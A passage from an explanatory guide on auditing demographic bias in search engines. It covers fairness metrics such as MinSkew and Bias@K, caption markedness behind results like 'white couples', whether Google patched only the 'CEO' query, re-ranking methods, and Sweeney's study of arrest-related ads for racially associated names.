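MinSkew averages below zero even for a ranking that ignores gender, because one group is almost always slightly underrepresented. If a ranking drew 100 candidates at random from a very large pool with 30% women, the average would be about −0.09. A value below −0.011 therefore shows that these lists lacked the near-perfect balance in LinkedIn's report, but not that the ranking disadvantages women. The better evidence for a disadvantage is that women were consistently the underrepresented group.

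The auditors couldn't determine why. Women may have had lower scores for likelihood of replying, which LinkedIn doesn't display. LinkedIn may also have changed its method since 2019, or applied it to a wider list than the auditors saw, because their account could reach only people within three steps of the account holder in LinkedIn's network. The auditors repeated queries over five days and found that women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about 7 percentage points. Some of the people who disappeared may have found jobs and others may have been ranked lower, but the auditors couldn't distinguish these cases from outside LinkedIn.

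### Choosing a target for the ranking

LinkedIn's method takes the pool's mix as its target, so it counts a ranking as fair if it adds no skew of its own. A company could also set a target that makes the ranking compensate for a skewed pool. Both are cases of one formula:

target = pool share + λ × (base rate − pool share)

The target is the pool share when λ = 0 and the base rate when λ = 1. In the architect example, the page with 25% women is 5 percentage points below the pool share and 15 below the base rate.

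The Fair Ranking track at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used such targets between 2019 and 2022. In its later tasks, on Wikipedia articles, the organisers averaged the mix among relevant articles with a population standard for some groups. That corresponds to λ = 0.5, so the target for the architect page would be 35%, and the ranking would have to make up half of the pool's shortfall. Setting λ, like choosing a base rate, means deciding how far a search engine should make up for the web leaving some people out.

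Some measures use the engine's whole index instead of the pool. Gezici and Saygin (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Educational Videos*, describe one that compares a group's share of the results with its share of all indexed documents. This mixes the effect of the ranking with the effect of the query. If 45% of the people in an index were women but only 30% of its architects, a ranking of architects that matched the 30% would look biased by 15 points. In their audit of YouTube, Gezici and Saygin compare results with an equal split instead, arguing that a narrator's gender should make no difference to a search for a lesson.

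### Image models on fixed collections

Researchers who run their own search model avoid many of these problems because they choose the collection and can inspect every picture. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested two kinds of image-search model on MS-COCO and Flickr30K, two public collections of captioned photographs. One kind was trained on such collections and the other on a vast number of images and texts from across the internet. Both returned gender-imbalanced results for queries that mentioned no gender.

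Their measure, Bias@K, starts with the difference between the number of men and women in the top K results for one query:

Δ = (pictures of men − pictures of women) ÷ (pictures of men + pictures of women)

Δ is 0 if the top K results show neither men nor women. Bias@K is the average of Δ over all the gender-neutral queries, so it runs from −1 (only women) to +1 (only men).

A Δ of 0 means an equal split, which may be far from the mix in the collection. The invented page with 5 women and 15 men has Δ = 0.5. If 30% of the matching people in the collection are women, a random order would give 0.4 on average, so only 0.1 of the 0.5 is due to the ranking. With a fixed collection, an auditor can correct for this by subtracting the Δ of all matching pictures from the Δ of the page. Averaging Δ over queries also lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

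The strongest evidence that the models contributed to the imbalance comes from attempts to fix them. Wang and colleagues balanced the examples by gender while training the first model. For the second, which was already trained, they removed the parts of its numerical description of each picture that carried the most information about gender. Both changes significantly reduced the bias on the same photographs, so the reduction came from the models. No outside auditor can run this experiment on Google, and a result for a research model doesn't transfer to a commercial engine, which uses many more signals.

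The pool can also be hard to define with these models, because they score every picture in the collection against the query and sort the scores, without first selecting the pictures that match. Kulshrestha and colleagues point out that many modern search systems work this way, which makes it hard to separate the bias of the material from that of the ranking. An auditor can still set a cut-off, such as all pictures that human judges consider relevant, but the two parts of the gap will change with the cut-off.

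### What only the company can settle

Several causes could produce the same page with 25% women. The table lists the main ones and the data that would tell them apart.

| Possible cause | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The index contains few pictures of women architects | a random sample of all indexed pictures of architects |
| The engine fails to match some of these pictures with the query, for example because of their captions | the pictures that reached the ranking stage |
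| The ranking rewards something linked with gender, such as a website's popularity | each picture's score, divided by signal |
| Users click more on men, and the engine learns from clicks | click records from pages whose order the company has shuffled |
| A correction step hides a larger skew | the order of results before and after the correction |
| Legal removals or safety filters affect one group more | a record of what was removed, and why |

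Clicks are the hardest of these to trace because they are both an effect and a cause of rank. Gezici and Saygin explain that users tend to click on the top results, and that the engine may use these clicks in its next ranking. A small early advantage for men could grow in this way. Orphanou and colleagues mention two studies in which users contributed to bias. People searching Mendeley, an academic reference service, disproportionately favoured articles by authors who shared their national origin. On freelance job sites, women and people of colour appeared lower in the rankings, partly because other users rated them lower.

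Ordinary click records can't show whether users prefer pictures of men or just click on results near the top of the page. If the company shuffled the results for a small fraction of searches, pictures of men and women would appear in the same positions on average, and any remaining difference in clicks would come from the users or from other qualities of the pictures. The company could also rerun old queries with one signal switched off. If removing website popularity raised women's share from 25% to 28%, that signal would account for three of the five points of ranking skew.

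Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn for access to the search tool that doesn't depend on a personal account, documentation of how results are ranked and reordered, figures on the mix of groups in each state or metropolitan area, and test profiles that real recruiters can't see. Test profiles would allow an experiment like the résumé studies in the job market, using two profiles that differ only in gender. The team tried to create such profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks got in the way, and the attempt raised ethical concerns.

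Internal data may still lack a demographic label for each person, which is what an auditor needs most. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, so it estimates the rest from names and locations. Image engines have even less information, because most of the people in the pictures are not their users. An auditor with a list of the pictures in Google's pool for "architect" would therefore also need the pictures themselves, and would have to label a sample of them in the same way as those on the results page.

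## Why does a search for "white couple" show mixed couples?

Claims that a search engine favours one race often rest on screenshots of two image searches that differ by one word, such as "black couples" and "white couples". The person posting them probably chose those queries because the results were striking, and the comparison has no base rate. Unlike the neutral queries in most audits, these name a group, so the results depend on how often people write that group's name beside a picture.

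### Four comparisons

On 6 June 2016 Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old in Virginia, posted a video of himself searching Google Images. "Three black teenagers" returned police mugshots, and "three white teenagers" returned stock photos of relaxed, smiling teenagers. Twitter users shared the video more than 67,000 times within days, according to Splinter's *'Black teenagers' vs. 'white teenagers'* (2016). Some accused Google of racism, but Alli didn't, though he thought the company should have more control over its results. HuffPost UK's *Three Black Teenagers* (2016) repeated both searches and found the same contrast. When Splinter's reporter tried "three asian teenagers", the results were nearly all girls, often scantily clad.

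The next well-known pair of searches led people to accuse Google of the opposite bias. The screenshots in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* (2019) show only Black couples for "black couples" but interracial couples for "white couples". Douglas Murray made the same comparison in a 2019 book and also compared "gay couples" with "straight couples". The opinion piece *Four Years Later Google's Search Bias is as Blatant as Ever* (The Line of Fire, 2023) treats his examples as damning and rejects Google's explanation on the grounds that search engines are so sophisticated.

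In August 2020, people noticed that a search for "white American doctor" returned pictures of Black doctors. TUC Mag (2020) reported that some Twitter users concluded that the search engine was biased or that someone had hacked it.

Google received similar complaints about searches with racial and ethnic terms in September 2025. It replied that search engines "reflect how things on the web are labeled" and rely mainly on the text around an image (quoted in PPC Land, 2025). Google called this a long-standing technical challenge for all search engines and invited users to compare its results with its rivals'.

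### The words beside the picture

Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, said that people who post a picture of a white couple tend to write just "couple", but mention "white" when the couple is mixed. Google's image search depends heavily on words, so a search for "white couples" finds the pictures where somebody wrote "white".

Linguists call this habit markedness. Speakers name a trait only when it departs from what they take as the default. That is why people say "female surgeon" and "male nurse" more often than "male surgeon" and "female nurse".

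In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 captioned photos of couples, the engine returns every photo whose caption contains the word "white".

| Couples | Photos | Captions with "white" | Photos returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Mixed | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.9% | 39 |

Mixed couples are 10% of the collection and 77% of the results (30 of 39), although nobody has told the engine to prefer them. In general,

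odds of a mixed couple in the results = odds in the collection × (labelling rate for mixed couples ÷ labelling rate for white couples)

Here the ratio of mixed to white couples in the results is (100 ÷ 900) × (30 ÷ 1), or 3.3 to 1. With nine white couples for every mixed one, mixed couples are the majority of results if their captions mention "white" more than nine times as often. The result depends heavily on how often captions of white couples say "white". If 5% did instead of 1%, the engine would return 45 white couples, and the mixed share would fall to 40%.

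This simple model doesn't fully explain the screenshots. A caption that contrasts a white partner with a Black one usually names both races, so a search for "black couples" should find the same photos. Suppose the other partner is Black in all 30 of the mixed photos returned, and the collection also holds 100 Black couples, half of them with "black" in the caption. The search for "black couples" would then return 50 Black couples and 30 mixed ones, but the 2019 screenshot showed only Black couples. Ranking could account for the difference. "Black couple" is a natural caption for two Black people, so an engine that ranks exact phrases first would fill the page with them. If few captions contain the phrase "white couple", the engine would have to use pictures where the two words appear separately in the nearby text.

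The model also has to account for the search "three white teenagers", which mostly did return white teenagers, probably because those pictures were stock photos. Sellers of stock photos have an incentive to name race because buyers search for it.

The doctors may be a different case. Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Shows Black Doctors in a Search for White Ones* (2020) traced one of the pictures to a stock photo page whose main heading contained the words "White American Doctor". The heading may not have been contrasting races. A hypothetical caption such as "African American doctor on white background" contains all three words of the query, but "white" describes the background, an ambiguity like that of "baker" in the job searches.

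### Do people leave out "white"?

Several studies of picture captions allow a test of Sullivan's claim. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a collection of over 30,000 photos, each with five descriptions by paid online workers. Among the photos with "baby" in a description, van Miltenburg counted 504 white babies, 66 Asian and 36 Black. The workers mentioned race or skin colour for five of the white babies (1%), three of the Asian ones (5%) and four of the Black ones (11%). These counts are tiny, but they are consistent with Sullivan's claim. The captions could also easily confuse a search that only matches words. Six photos had the words "white baby" in a description, and two of those described a white baby stroller.

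Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of the same 1,014 photos. The workers who wrote the Dutch and German descriptions called people white only when someone of another ethnicity was in the same photo. The English descriptions followed the same pattern, with five exceptions. This is close to what Sullivan described.

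The default depends on who is writing the description. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which English-speaking workers described a woman as Asian, while Chinese workers described her as middle-aged. Japanese workers often wrote "foreign" when describing photos taken mostly in Europe and the United States.

A larger study gives the idea of contrast weaker support. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched the human-written captions in the COCO collection for racial terms. Workers named the race of people who appeared white 0.03% of the time and of people who appeared Black 0.54% of the time, an 18-fold difference. But only 26.9% of the captions that called someone white also named a person of another race. If that figure applied to couples, about a quarter of the results for "white couple" would be mixed,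 not three quarters. The share for couples is probably higher, because the 26.9% leaves out mixed pictures whose captions name only one person's race, and because people are more likely to compare two people posing as a couple than strangers in a street scene.

All these workers were paid to describe strangers, but people caption pictures on the web for other reasons. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suspect that some workers mentioned race only because they had to find something to say about a dull picture. Someone posting wedding photos doesn't have that problem, and a stock agency has commercial reasons to mention race every time.

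### A model trained on web captions

Evidence from the web itself is less direct. OpenAI's CLIP model learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text, and it scores how well any text fits any picture. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) gave it photos of faces from a collection balanced by race. For each face, they compared the score for "a photo of a person" with the scores for seven labels that named a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". The label that named no race scored highest for 47.9% of white faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5% or fewer of the faces in each of the other five groups.

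CLIP also had a default age. The label that didn't mention age was the best match for 57.9% of people in their thirties and 6.7% of people over 70.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, repeated the race test on three sets of faces. The plain label scored higher than "white" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces, but higher than the matching race label for under 5% of Black and Asian faces in every set. The faces in one set were computer-generated to differ in race but otherwise be as alike as possible, so clothing or background can't explain the result. The default for gender was much less stable. Wolfe and Caliskan had found that CLIP left men unmarked more often than women (26.7% against 15.2%), but Hausladen and colleagues found this in only one of their three sets.

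The simplest explanation for a white default in a model trained on web captions is that people on the web seldom write "white". Wolfe and Caliskan's test doesn't show that an engine built on CLIP would fail on "white couple", though. They compared several labels for one picture, while a search compares many pictures for one query. A picture of a white couple could score higher for "white couple" than a picture of a mixed couple does, even if both score higher still for "couple".

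Girrbach and colleagues provide the race labels for their collection of captioned web pictures on request. With these labels, a researcher could measure how often "white" appears beside pictures that show only white people and how often it appears beside pictures of mixed groups, instead of assuming these rates, as the invented example did.

The same collection has evidence about the mugshots. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Black people appeared in the matching pictures 51% more often than in the collection as a whole, and white people 22% less often. A picture of a Black person was therefore about twice as likely as one of a white person to have a caption with one of these words (1.51 ÷ 0.78). This fits Google's 2016 statement that its results reflect how often different kinds of pictures appear online and how people describe them.

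### Who is responsible for the skew?

A correct explanation of a skew doesn't settle whether Google should leave it in place. In a *Washington Post* story that NDTV republished in 2016, Safiya Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to Google disclaiming responsibility for its results: "If Google is not responsible for its algorithm, who is?" In the same story, law professor David Oppenheimer argued that software that reproduces people's preferences also reproduces the discrimination in them, even if nobody intended it.

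Google decides how much weight to give to the words near a picture, the picture's popularity and what image-recognition software detects in it, so Search Engine Journal's comparison of Google to a mirror is incomplete. The company has also intervened in individual cases. According to Splinter, in 2009 Google seemed to remove a racist picture of Michelle Obama that had ranked high in searches for her.

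In the teenagers' case, the wording of captions explains why the mugshots matched the query but not why they came first. A press report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 53* points out that a search for "three black teenagers" on the stock photo site Shutterstock brought up cheerful pictures, so suitable photos with suitable labels existed. HuffPost UK reports a suggestion that few businesses buy such photos, so they rank below crime stories, which people share widely. If so, the engine was treating popularity as a sign of relevance, which is Google's choice. For a query that doesn't mention crime, Google could have ranked mugshots lower without judging anyone's race.

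The results for "white couple" are harder to fix. The Line of Fire is right that Google need not depend on captions alone, since it also uses computer vision. But to check that both people in a picture are white, Google would have to classify strangers by race, and even Girrbach and colleagues' two human coders agreed only moderately when they did this. Many people would probably object more to being classified this way than to a page of mixed couples.

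### News stories in the results

Once a comparison goes viral, the search results change because people write about it. Articles about "three black teenagers" contain the exact phrase, usually next to a collage of the screenshots, so an engine that relies on nearby words will treat those images as strong matches. By the time Complex (2016) covered Alli's video, the results already included images from articles about the controversy. The *Washington Post* story reports that photo montages from news coverage had appeared in both searches, and that a video search for "three white teenagers" returned news clips about the controversy.

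This happens most easily with queries that few pages match. In the invented example, 39 photos matched "white couple". If 20 websites then published articles about the complaint, each with a picture of a mixed couple, 50 of the 59 matches would be mixed, and the share of white couples would fall from 23% to 15%. Anyone who repeated the search to check the claim would find more support for it than before. The effect was the opposite for the teenagers, because the montages took places in the results that mugshots might have had.

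Coverage of a prejudice can have the same effect before anyone complains about the search engine. In 2016, and again in June 2020, people compared searches for "professional hairstyles" with searches for "unprofessional hairstyles", which returned mostly Black people. LaCapria (2020), in *‘Unprofessional Hairstyles for Men or Women’ Versus ‘Professional Hairstyles for Men or Women’*, quotes Cathy Edwards of Google Images, who said that many of the pictures came from articles denouncing discrimination against Black people's hair. A *Guardian* journalist had found the same in 2016 by clicking through to the pages, many of them by people of colour protesting against rules on hair. But somebody who looked only at the grid of pictures saw Black hair under the word "unprofessional". Google had added captions to make the context clearer, and Edwards acknowledged that the association could still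 be painful to see.

LaCapria ran the searches on 19 June, 13 days after the tweets, and could not settle whether the claim was true because the results by then included collages and articles about bias, and Google might have changed its ranking.

An auditor who tests a famous query should open the page behind every picture, mark the pages that discuss search results, and report each demographic group's share of the pictures with and without those pages. The auditor can also test variants that nobody has written about, such as "four black teenagers", which should return much the same material without the news coverage.

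### Labels or deliberate adjustment?

Some people who shared the "white couples" screenshots suspected Google had altered the results on purpose. Outsiders can run a few checks that would provide evidence for or against this.

| Check | If labels are the cause | If one company has adjusted its results |
|---|---|---|
| The same query on a rival engine | similar results | different results |
| The query without the group's name ("couple") | plenty of white couples | fewer white couples than on other engines |
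| Another word for the group ("Caucasian") | results change with the habits of people who use that word | little change |
| The text beside each picture | "white" appears next to the mixed couples | mixed couples without the word outrank white couples with it |

Informal checks have found similar results on Google and Bing. HuffPost UK compared the searches for teenagers in 2016, and Search Engine Journal compared those for doctors in 2020, but neither gave counts. The similarity makes it unlikely that a decision at Google alone caused the results, though both companies could have made similar adjustments.

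Results for queries that don't name a group also count against the idea that search engines hide white people. In 2015 the designer Johanna Burai searched Google for "hand" and got almost only white hands, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The Next Web (2017) counted white families in 87 of the first 100 pictures for "happy family" at the photo agency Getty Images and in 95 of 100 at Alamy, and found Google's results somewhat more diverse than Getty's. In 2022 Gleason and colleagues found that results on Google and Bing also skewed towards light skin. These searches also matter more to users, because few people type "white couple" when "couple" already brings up white couples.

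Search Engine Journal also searched for "Caucasian doctors" and got the expected pictures of white doctors. A company trying to replace white doctors is unlikely to have missed such an obvious synonym. Searches in other languages are a similar test. If Japanese writers do mark white people as foreign, a Japanese search for white couples should return more of them than an English one does.

Reading the captions is the most informative check, and the slowest. One person should classify the couples without seeing the captions, and another should record whether each caption contains "white" without seeing the pictures. The auditor also has to check results further down the list. If white couples with "white couple" in their captions appear only at position 200, below mixed couples whose captions have just the word "white", the captions can't be the whole cause. The company may have adjusted the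 results deliberately, or the mixed couples may come from more popular websites. Only the company's ranking records could show which.

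## Does a corrected result mean the bias is gone?

In 2013, women were 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO" and 27% of US chief executives. By early 2022, the share of women in those results matched the labour statistics, according to the University of Washington. But a company can adjust the results for one famous query without changing the others, so repeating that query is weak evidence about the engine as a whole. Feng and Shah, two researchers at the university, tested whether Google had done this.

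### Ten jobs, with and without a country

Feng and Shah took ten occupations from Kay and colleagues' study, including nurse, cook, engineer and truck driver. They searched for each job title alone and then with "United States" added, on Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia). They saved up to 200 images per search, more than 18,000 in all.

Google's first screen of results for "CEO" had at least four images with women, while the first screen for "CEO United States" had one. "CEO UK" returned only men, and Bing's results followed the same pattern. Feng and Shah concluded that the companies had fixed the famous query but not the cause of the bias, an approach Shah compared to whack-a-mole.

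On all four main engines, adding the country to the search query changed the share of women, most clearly in the first 50 images. The results with the country added differed from US labour statistics, showing too many women for some jobs and too few for others. Including images further down the results sometimes closed the gap.

To score a list, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

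D(k) = T × ln(T ÷ P) + (1 − T) × ln((1 − T) ÷ (1 − P))

T is women's share of the occupation and P is their share of the first k images. D(k) is 0 when T and P match. The score for the list is the average of D(k) over every k, so images near the top count most.

The formula gives infinity if the first k images show only men, so the researchers must have replaced zero with a small number. One of their test lists puts 100 women ahead of 100 men, and its published score, 2.046, is what the formula gives if zero becomes 0.0001. With 0.01, it would score 0.90. Using 0.0001 means that a run of men at the top raises the score a lot. For example, with a base rate of 27%, an invented list of 200 images with a woman in every ninth place (11% women) scores 0.18. Another that opens with 16 men and then has a woman in every fourth place (23% women) scores 0.17.

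On Google, "CEO United States" scored 0.172, which either kind of list could produce. "Software developer United States" scored higher, at 0.189, and the lowest scores were for engineers (0.040) and police officers (0.049). The paper doesn't give scores for the plain job titles, so readers can't compare the two versions job by job.

### Was only the famous query fixed?

Adding a country may change which images match a search. A stock photo of a model in a suit is a good match for "CEO", but few agencies would caption it "CEO United States". Pages with all three words are more likely to be about real people, such as the heads of large companies. Women led 24 of the Fortune 500 companies in 2014, so accurate pictures of that group would have shown almost all men. If the two queries find different people, their results can differ even if the search engine hasn't corrected either one.

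Similarly, when Naik (2023) added adjectives such as "Ethiopian" and "American" to image generator prompts in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, flags dominated the pictures. Words that don't refer to a place can also affect results. Ulloa and colleagues found that adding "intelligent" to "person" worked against women on Google and Baidu.

Results from the other engines also count against the idea of a fix. Kay and colleagues had criticised Google, so Naver and Yandex had little reason to correct anything, yet adding the country to the query changed their results too. Results for "CEO" looked balanced on Bing and Google at the same time. Both companies may have intervened, or the web may have gained more pictures of women labelled "CEO".

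The timing of any fix is also unclear. Feng and Shah say Google changed the results after Kay and colleagues' study drew attention in 2015, but Pew Research Center still found only 10% women in pictures of chief executives in 2018. The University of Washington says Google has claimed to have fixed the problem, but does not quote the company. Google declined to comment on the original study, according to the Eticas Foundation. Safiya Noble told The Markup that companies respond to their critics' findings even while denying them. A deliberate fix is plausible, but nobody outside Google has shown that it happened.

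Feng and Shah's better evidence is that searches for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" returned significantly different shares of women, especially with "United States" added, even though the terms name the same job. One would expect this if Google had corrected the results for only one of the terms, but it could also happen if company biographies spell the title out and headlines abbreviate it. The difference shrank further down the list of results.

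To decide between these explanations, an auditor should add "United States" to job titles that nobody has written about. All ten of Feng and Shah's occupations came from a published audit, so they can't be used for this test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor picks 20 obscure senior jobs, such as "hospital administrator", and that adding the country lowers women's share by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If the share for "CEO" falls by 18 points, the extra 6 points are less than one standard deviation, so they don't show that "CEO" is unusual. To be significant at the 5% level, the share for "CEO" would have to fall further than the shares for all 20 other jobs, which would happen by chance one time in 21.

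The auditor could also look up the people in the pictures. If most of the men in the results for "CEO United States" run large companies, the base rate should be women's share of CEO jobs at large companies.

### The same searches years apart

The best evidence that Google's results didn't improve in general comes from *An Image of Society*, which compares results over time. For a job in which half the workers are women, women were 42% of the people pictured in 2020, compared with about 45% in Kay and colleagues' data. The paper calls the interval half a decade, counting from Kay and colleagues' publication in 2015, but they collected their images in July 2013, so it was seven years. The earlier estimate was uncertain by several points, so the comparison could have missed a small improvement, but not a large one across all jobs.

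No one seems to have repeated this comparison. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, which reviewed audits of image search in February 2026, cites none published after 2024. Gleason and colleagues collected their results in 2022 but didn't study job titles as such. It is therefore unknown whether Google still shows too few women in pictures of the typical job.

Results also fluctuate, so two measurements are weak evidence of a trend. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Biases over Time* (2019), a researcher labelled the first 200 images on Twitter for "#Doctor" and "#Nurse" every day for 21 days, and the gap between men's and women's shares varied significantly. Twitter's results probably change faster than Google's, since people post there all day. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* found more stability, with women's share a few points below the 42.5% of Swiss candidates who were women in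 both rounds.

Suppose, for illustration, that women's share of the results for one query varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, so a change of less than about 11 points could be noise. To show that the results for one famous query have improved, an auditor needs several measurements before the correction and several after it.

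### Why a result changes

A real change can have at least four causes. New images may have entered the index, the company may have changed its ranking for every query, users may have started clicking on different images, or someone may have corrected this query on purpose. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) notes that people are more likely to select images that match job stereotypes. If that preference weakened, an engine that learns from clicks would gradually show different people.

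These causes should change results in different ways. New photographs affect rival engines too, while a new ranking changes many unrelated queries on one engine at about the same time. A deliberate fix is likely to be abrupt and limited to a few queries. For example, when antisemitic memes appeared in Google's image results, Search Engine Land's *Antisemitic memes in image results highlight vulnerabilities in search* reported that they also appeared on Bing and DuckDuckGo. If they had then disappeared only from Google, the obvious explanation would have been that Google had intervened.

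Saved results pages are the most useful evidence for telling whether the ranking or the available material has changed. If the women on the new page are in old photographs that have moved up, for example from 80th place to tenth, the ranking has changed. New photographs mean that the material has changed.

When earlier researchers haven't kept or released such records, later auditors may be unable to explain why a result changed. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated two studies of how the video app's feed adapts to users, more than three years after the first. This took about nine person-months, partly because the published code was incomplete or missing. The earlier studies had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in 2025 the time spent watching a video had the strongest effect. Without the videos that the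 earlier studies had collected, the team couldn't tell whether TikTok's algorithm or only its content had changed. Auditors of image search would have the same problem because Google requires researchers to delete API data within two years.

### Queries held in reserve

An auditor who expects a company to react can keep some queries secret. The consumer agency from the earlier example has 60 US job titles. It publishes the results for 30, chosen at random, and keeps the other 30 secret. It also publishes a hash of the secret list, a short code computed from the list that doesn't reveal it, so that it can later prove the list hasn't changed.

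A year later, the agency repeats the audit for all 60 jobs. In an invented example, the average gap has shrunk by 9 points for the published jobs and by 2 for the sealed ones. New photographs and general changes to the ranking should affect both halves alike, so the 7-point difference probably came from the publicity. If the changes for individual jobs have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × 12 × √(2 ÷ 30), or 6.1 points, so the agency can just detect it.

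A reserve list works only once, because publishing its results makes those queries public too. Google can also see every request that comes through its research API, so the agency should mix the reserve queries with its other searches.

Testing reworded queries takes less work, but the auditor has to choose the wordings in advance. If women's share varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, the worst of 20 wordings will fall about 15 points below their average by chance. An auditor who reported only that wording would seem to have shown that the fix was superficial. Pre-registration prevents this. Before collecting any data, the auditor deposits a dated plan in a public archive, listing the queries, exclusion rules, measure and analysis. The plan includes the measure because Mosnar and colleagues found that changing it can reverse a conclusion.

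The remaining safeguard is to repeat the audit at regular intervals with the same methods. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues collected data on Google's warning banners in three waves between October 2023 and September 2024, using 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. In image search audits, the labelling method must also stay the same. Pew Research Center's figures are hard to compare with those from 2013 and 2020 because Pew used a program to label its images. Auditors who use human coders should mix some old images in with the new ones, since coders' standards may also change.

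### Reordering the results

Re-ranking adjusts the results of many queries with one rule. As in LinkedIn's method, the engine reorders the matching items to bring the top of the list closer to a target mix. Feng and Shah tested three versions on their saved images. The first swaps pictures at random, and the second does the same but is less likely to move those near the top. The third fills each place with the next picture from whichever gender is furthest below its base rate. The table gives the divergence scores for five of the Google searches with "United States" added. A lower score means a closer match to labour statistics.

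| Job | Original order | Random swaps (60% chance for each image) | Filling places by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.021 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| Primary school teacher | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.066 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.007 |

Random swaps help when one gender dominates the top of the list, but can do harm when the order was already close to the target. The third method does better, but it needs a base rate for every query and a gender label for every picture, and it can fail if the labels are wrong. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson, 2022) describes a method from Shopify that needs no labels. It picks pictures one at a time, favoring those that are relevant and unlike the ones already chosen, and a setting controls the balance between the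 two. Wang and colleagues changed the matching model instead of reordering the results. On Kay and colleagues' images, this cut by 42% the average difference in how well pictures of men and pictures of women matched a job title.

Feng and Shah didn't measure how much their reordering reduced relevance, but an invented example can illustrate the loss. An engine scores its first picture 1.00 and each later one 0.01 lower. The top 20 contain 5 women, and the target is 8. The engine replaces the men in places 17, 19 and 20 with the women from places 23, 27 and 30. The page's total relevance falls by 1.3%, from 18.10 to 17.86. The loss would be larger if the next women were much further down. The real loss may also be smaller than the measured one, because an engine that judges relevance by clicks will count some of its users' preference for stereotypical pictures as relevance.

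## How does the method carry over to text results, suggestions and AI answers?

Census data provides no benchmark for how often an ad should mention an arrest or how many insulting suggestions a group should attract, so auditors of text usually compare the output for one group with the output for another.

| Part of the service | What the auditor sends | What the auditor codes | What replaces the base rate |
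|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | names associated with one race | the wording of the ad | ads for names associated with another race |
| Text results | queries that name a group | the content of the linked pages | the same query with another group's name |
| Suggested searches | the opening words of a question about a group | the tone of each suggestion, and whether there is one | suggestions for other groups |
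| Keyword tools for advertisers | a group's name | the share of pornographic terms | terms for other groups |
| AI-written answers | questions, some of them many times | the people named and the sources linked | a real population, or the ordinary results for the same question |
| Image generators | short descriptions, many times each | the people in the pictures | a real population |

### Ads for 2,184 names

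Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, needed queries that would suggest a person's race without stating it. She chose 63 first names given far more often to Black babies or to white babies, nearly all from the résumé experiment and a study of California birth records. She then found real people with those names by searching Google for phrases such as "Ebony PhD" and by using PeekYou, a people-search site. This produced 2,184 full names, 835 with a Black-identifying first name and 1,349 with a white-identifying one. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of the first group looked Black and 96% of the second looked white. Some names were poor indicators, and only 48% of the Jamals looked Black.

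In September and October 2012 she searched for each name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google, clearing the browser's stored data before each search. Most of the 5,337 ads came from companies selling public records about the person. Instant Checkmate placed the most ads, and on Reuters it was the only one of these companies whose ads used the word "arrest". This made the ads simple to code, because a program can check for a word without a second person having to judge the ad.

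| Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Ads shown | 488 | 638 |
| Ads with the word "arrest" | 291 | 308 |
| Share of ads with the word | 60% | 48% |
| Share of all names searched | 35% | 23% |

The well-known figure of 25% comes from dividing 60 by 48. It leaves out that the company's ads also appeared more often with Black-identifying names. Across all the names she searched, Black-identifying names were about 50% more likely to appear beside an ad with the word "arrest".

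Sweeney's significance test treats the 1,126 ads as independent, though ads for people who share a first name may be alike. Among names associated with Black people, the share of ads suggesting an arrest record was 86% for DeShawn and 25% for Imani. Among names associated with white people, it was 81% for Dustin and 23% for Jill. If each first name counts once, the averages for the two groups are 59% and 47%, a difference of 12 points with a margin of error of about 8. The data still support a difference, but with less certainty than the original test implies.

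On google.com, 92% of the company's ads for Black-identifying names suggested a criminal record, compared with 80% for white-identifying names. The number of ads differed much more, at 366 compared with 66. That difference is harder to interpret because 16 of the 31 white-identifying first names got none of the company's ads there. Sweeney made over a third of her searches with a program. If Google showed the program fewer ads, and she used it mostly for white-identifying names, the collection method would exaggerate the difference.

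Sweeney could not determine whether the advertiser's targeting or searchers' clicks caused the difference. The founders of Instant Checkmate told her they had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, not first names. If true, this would be evidence against targeting as the cause. She also wondered whether the way Google stored ads for quick delivery favoured texts it had already loaded. Google replied that it did no racial profiling and that advertisers chose their own keywords.

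An auditor could also judge the ads by accuracy, looking up all 2,184 names in the company's database to check whether ads with the word "arrest" appeared for the names that had arrest records. Sweeney looked up only a few names, and the ads didn't match the records. The ad for her own name was false, and the company had arrest records for Kristen Sparrow but showed no ad for that name.

### Text results for "black girls"

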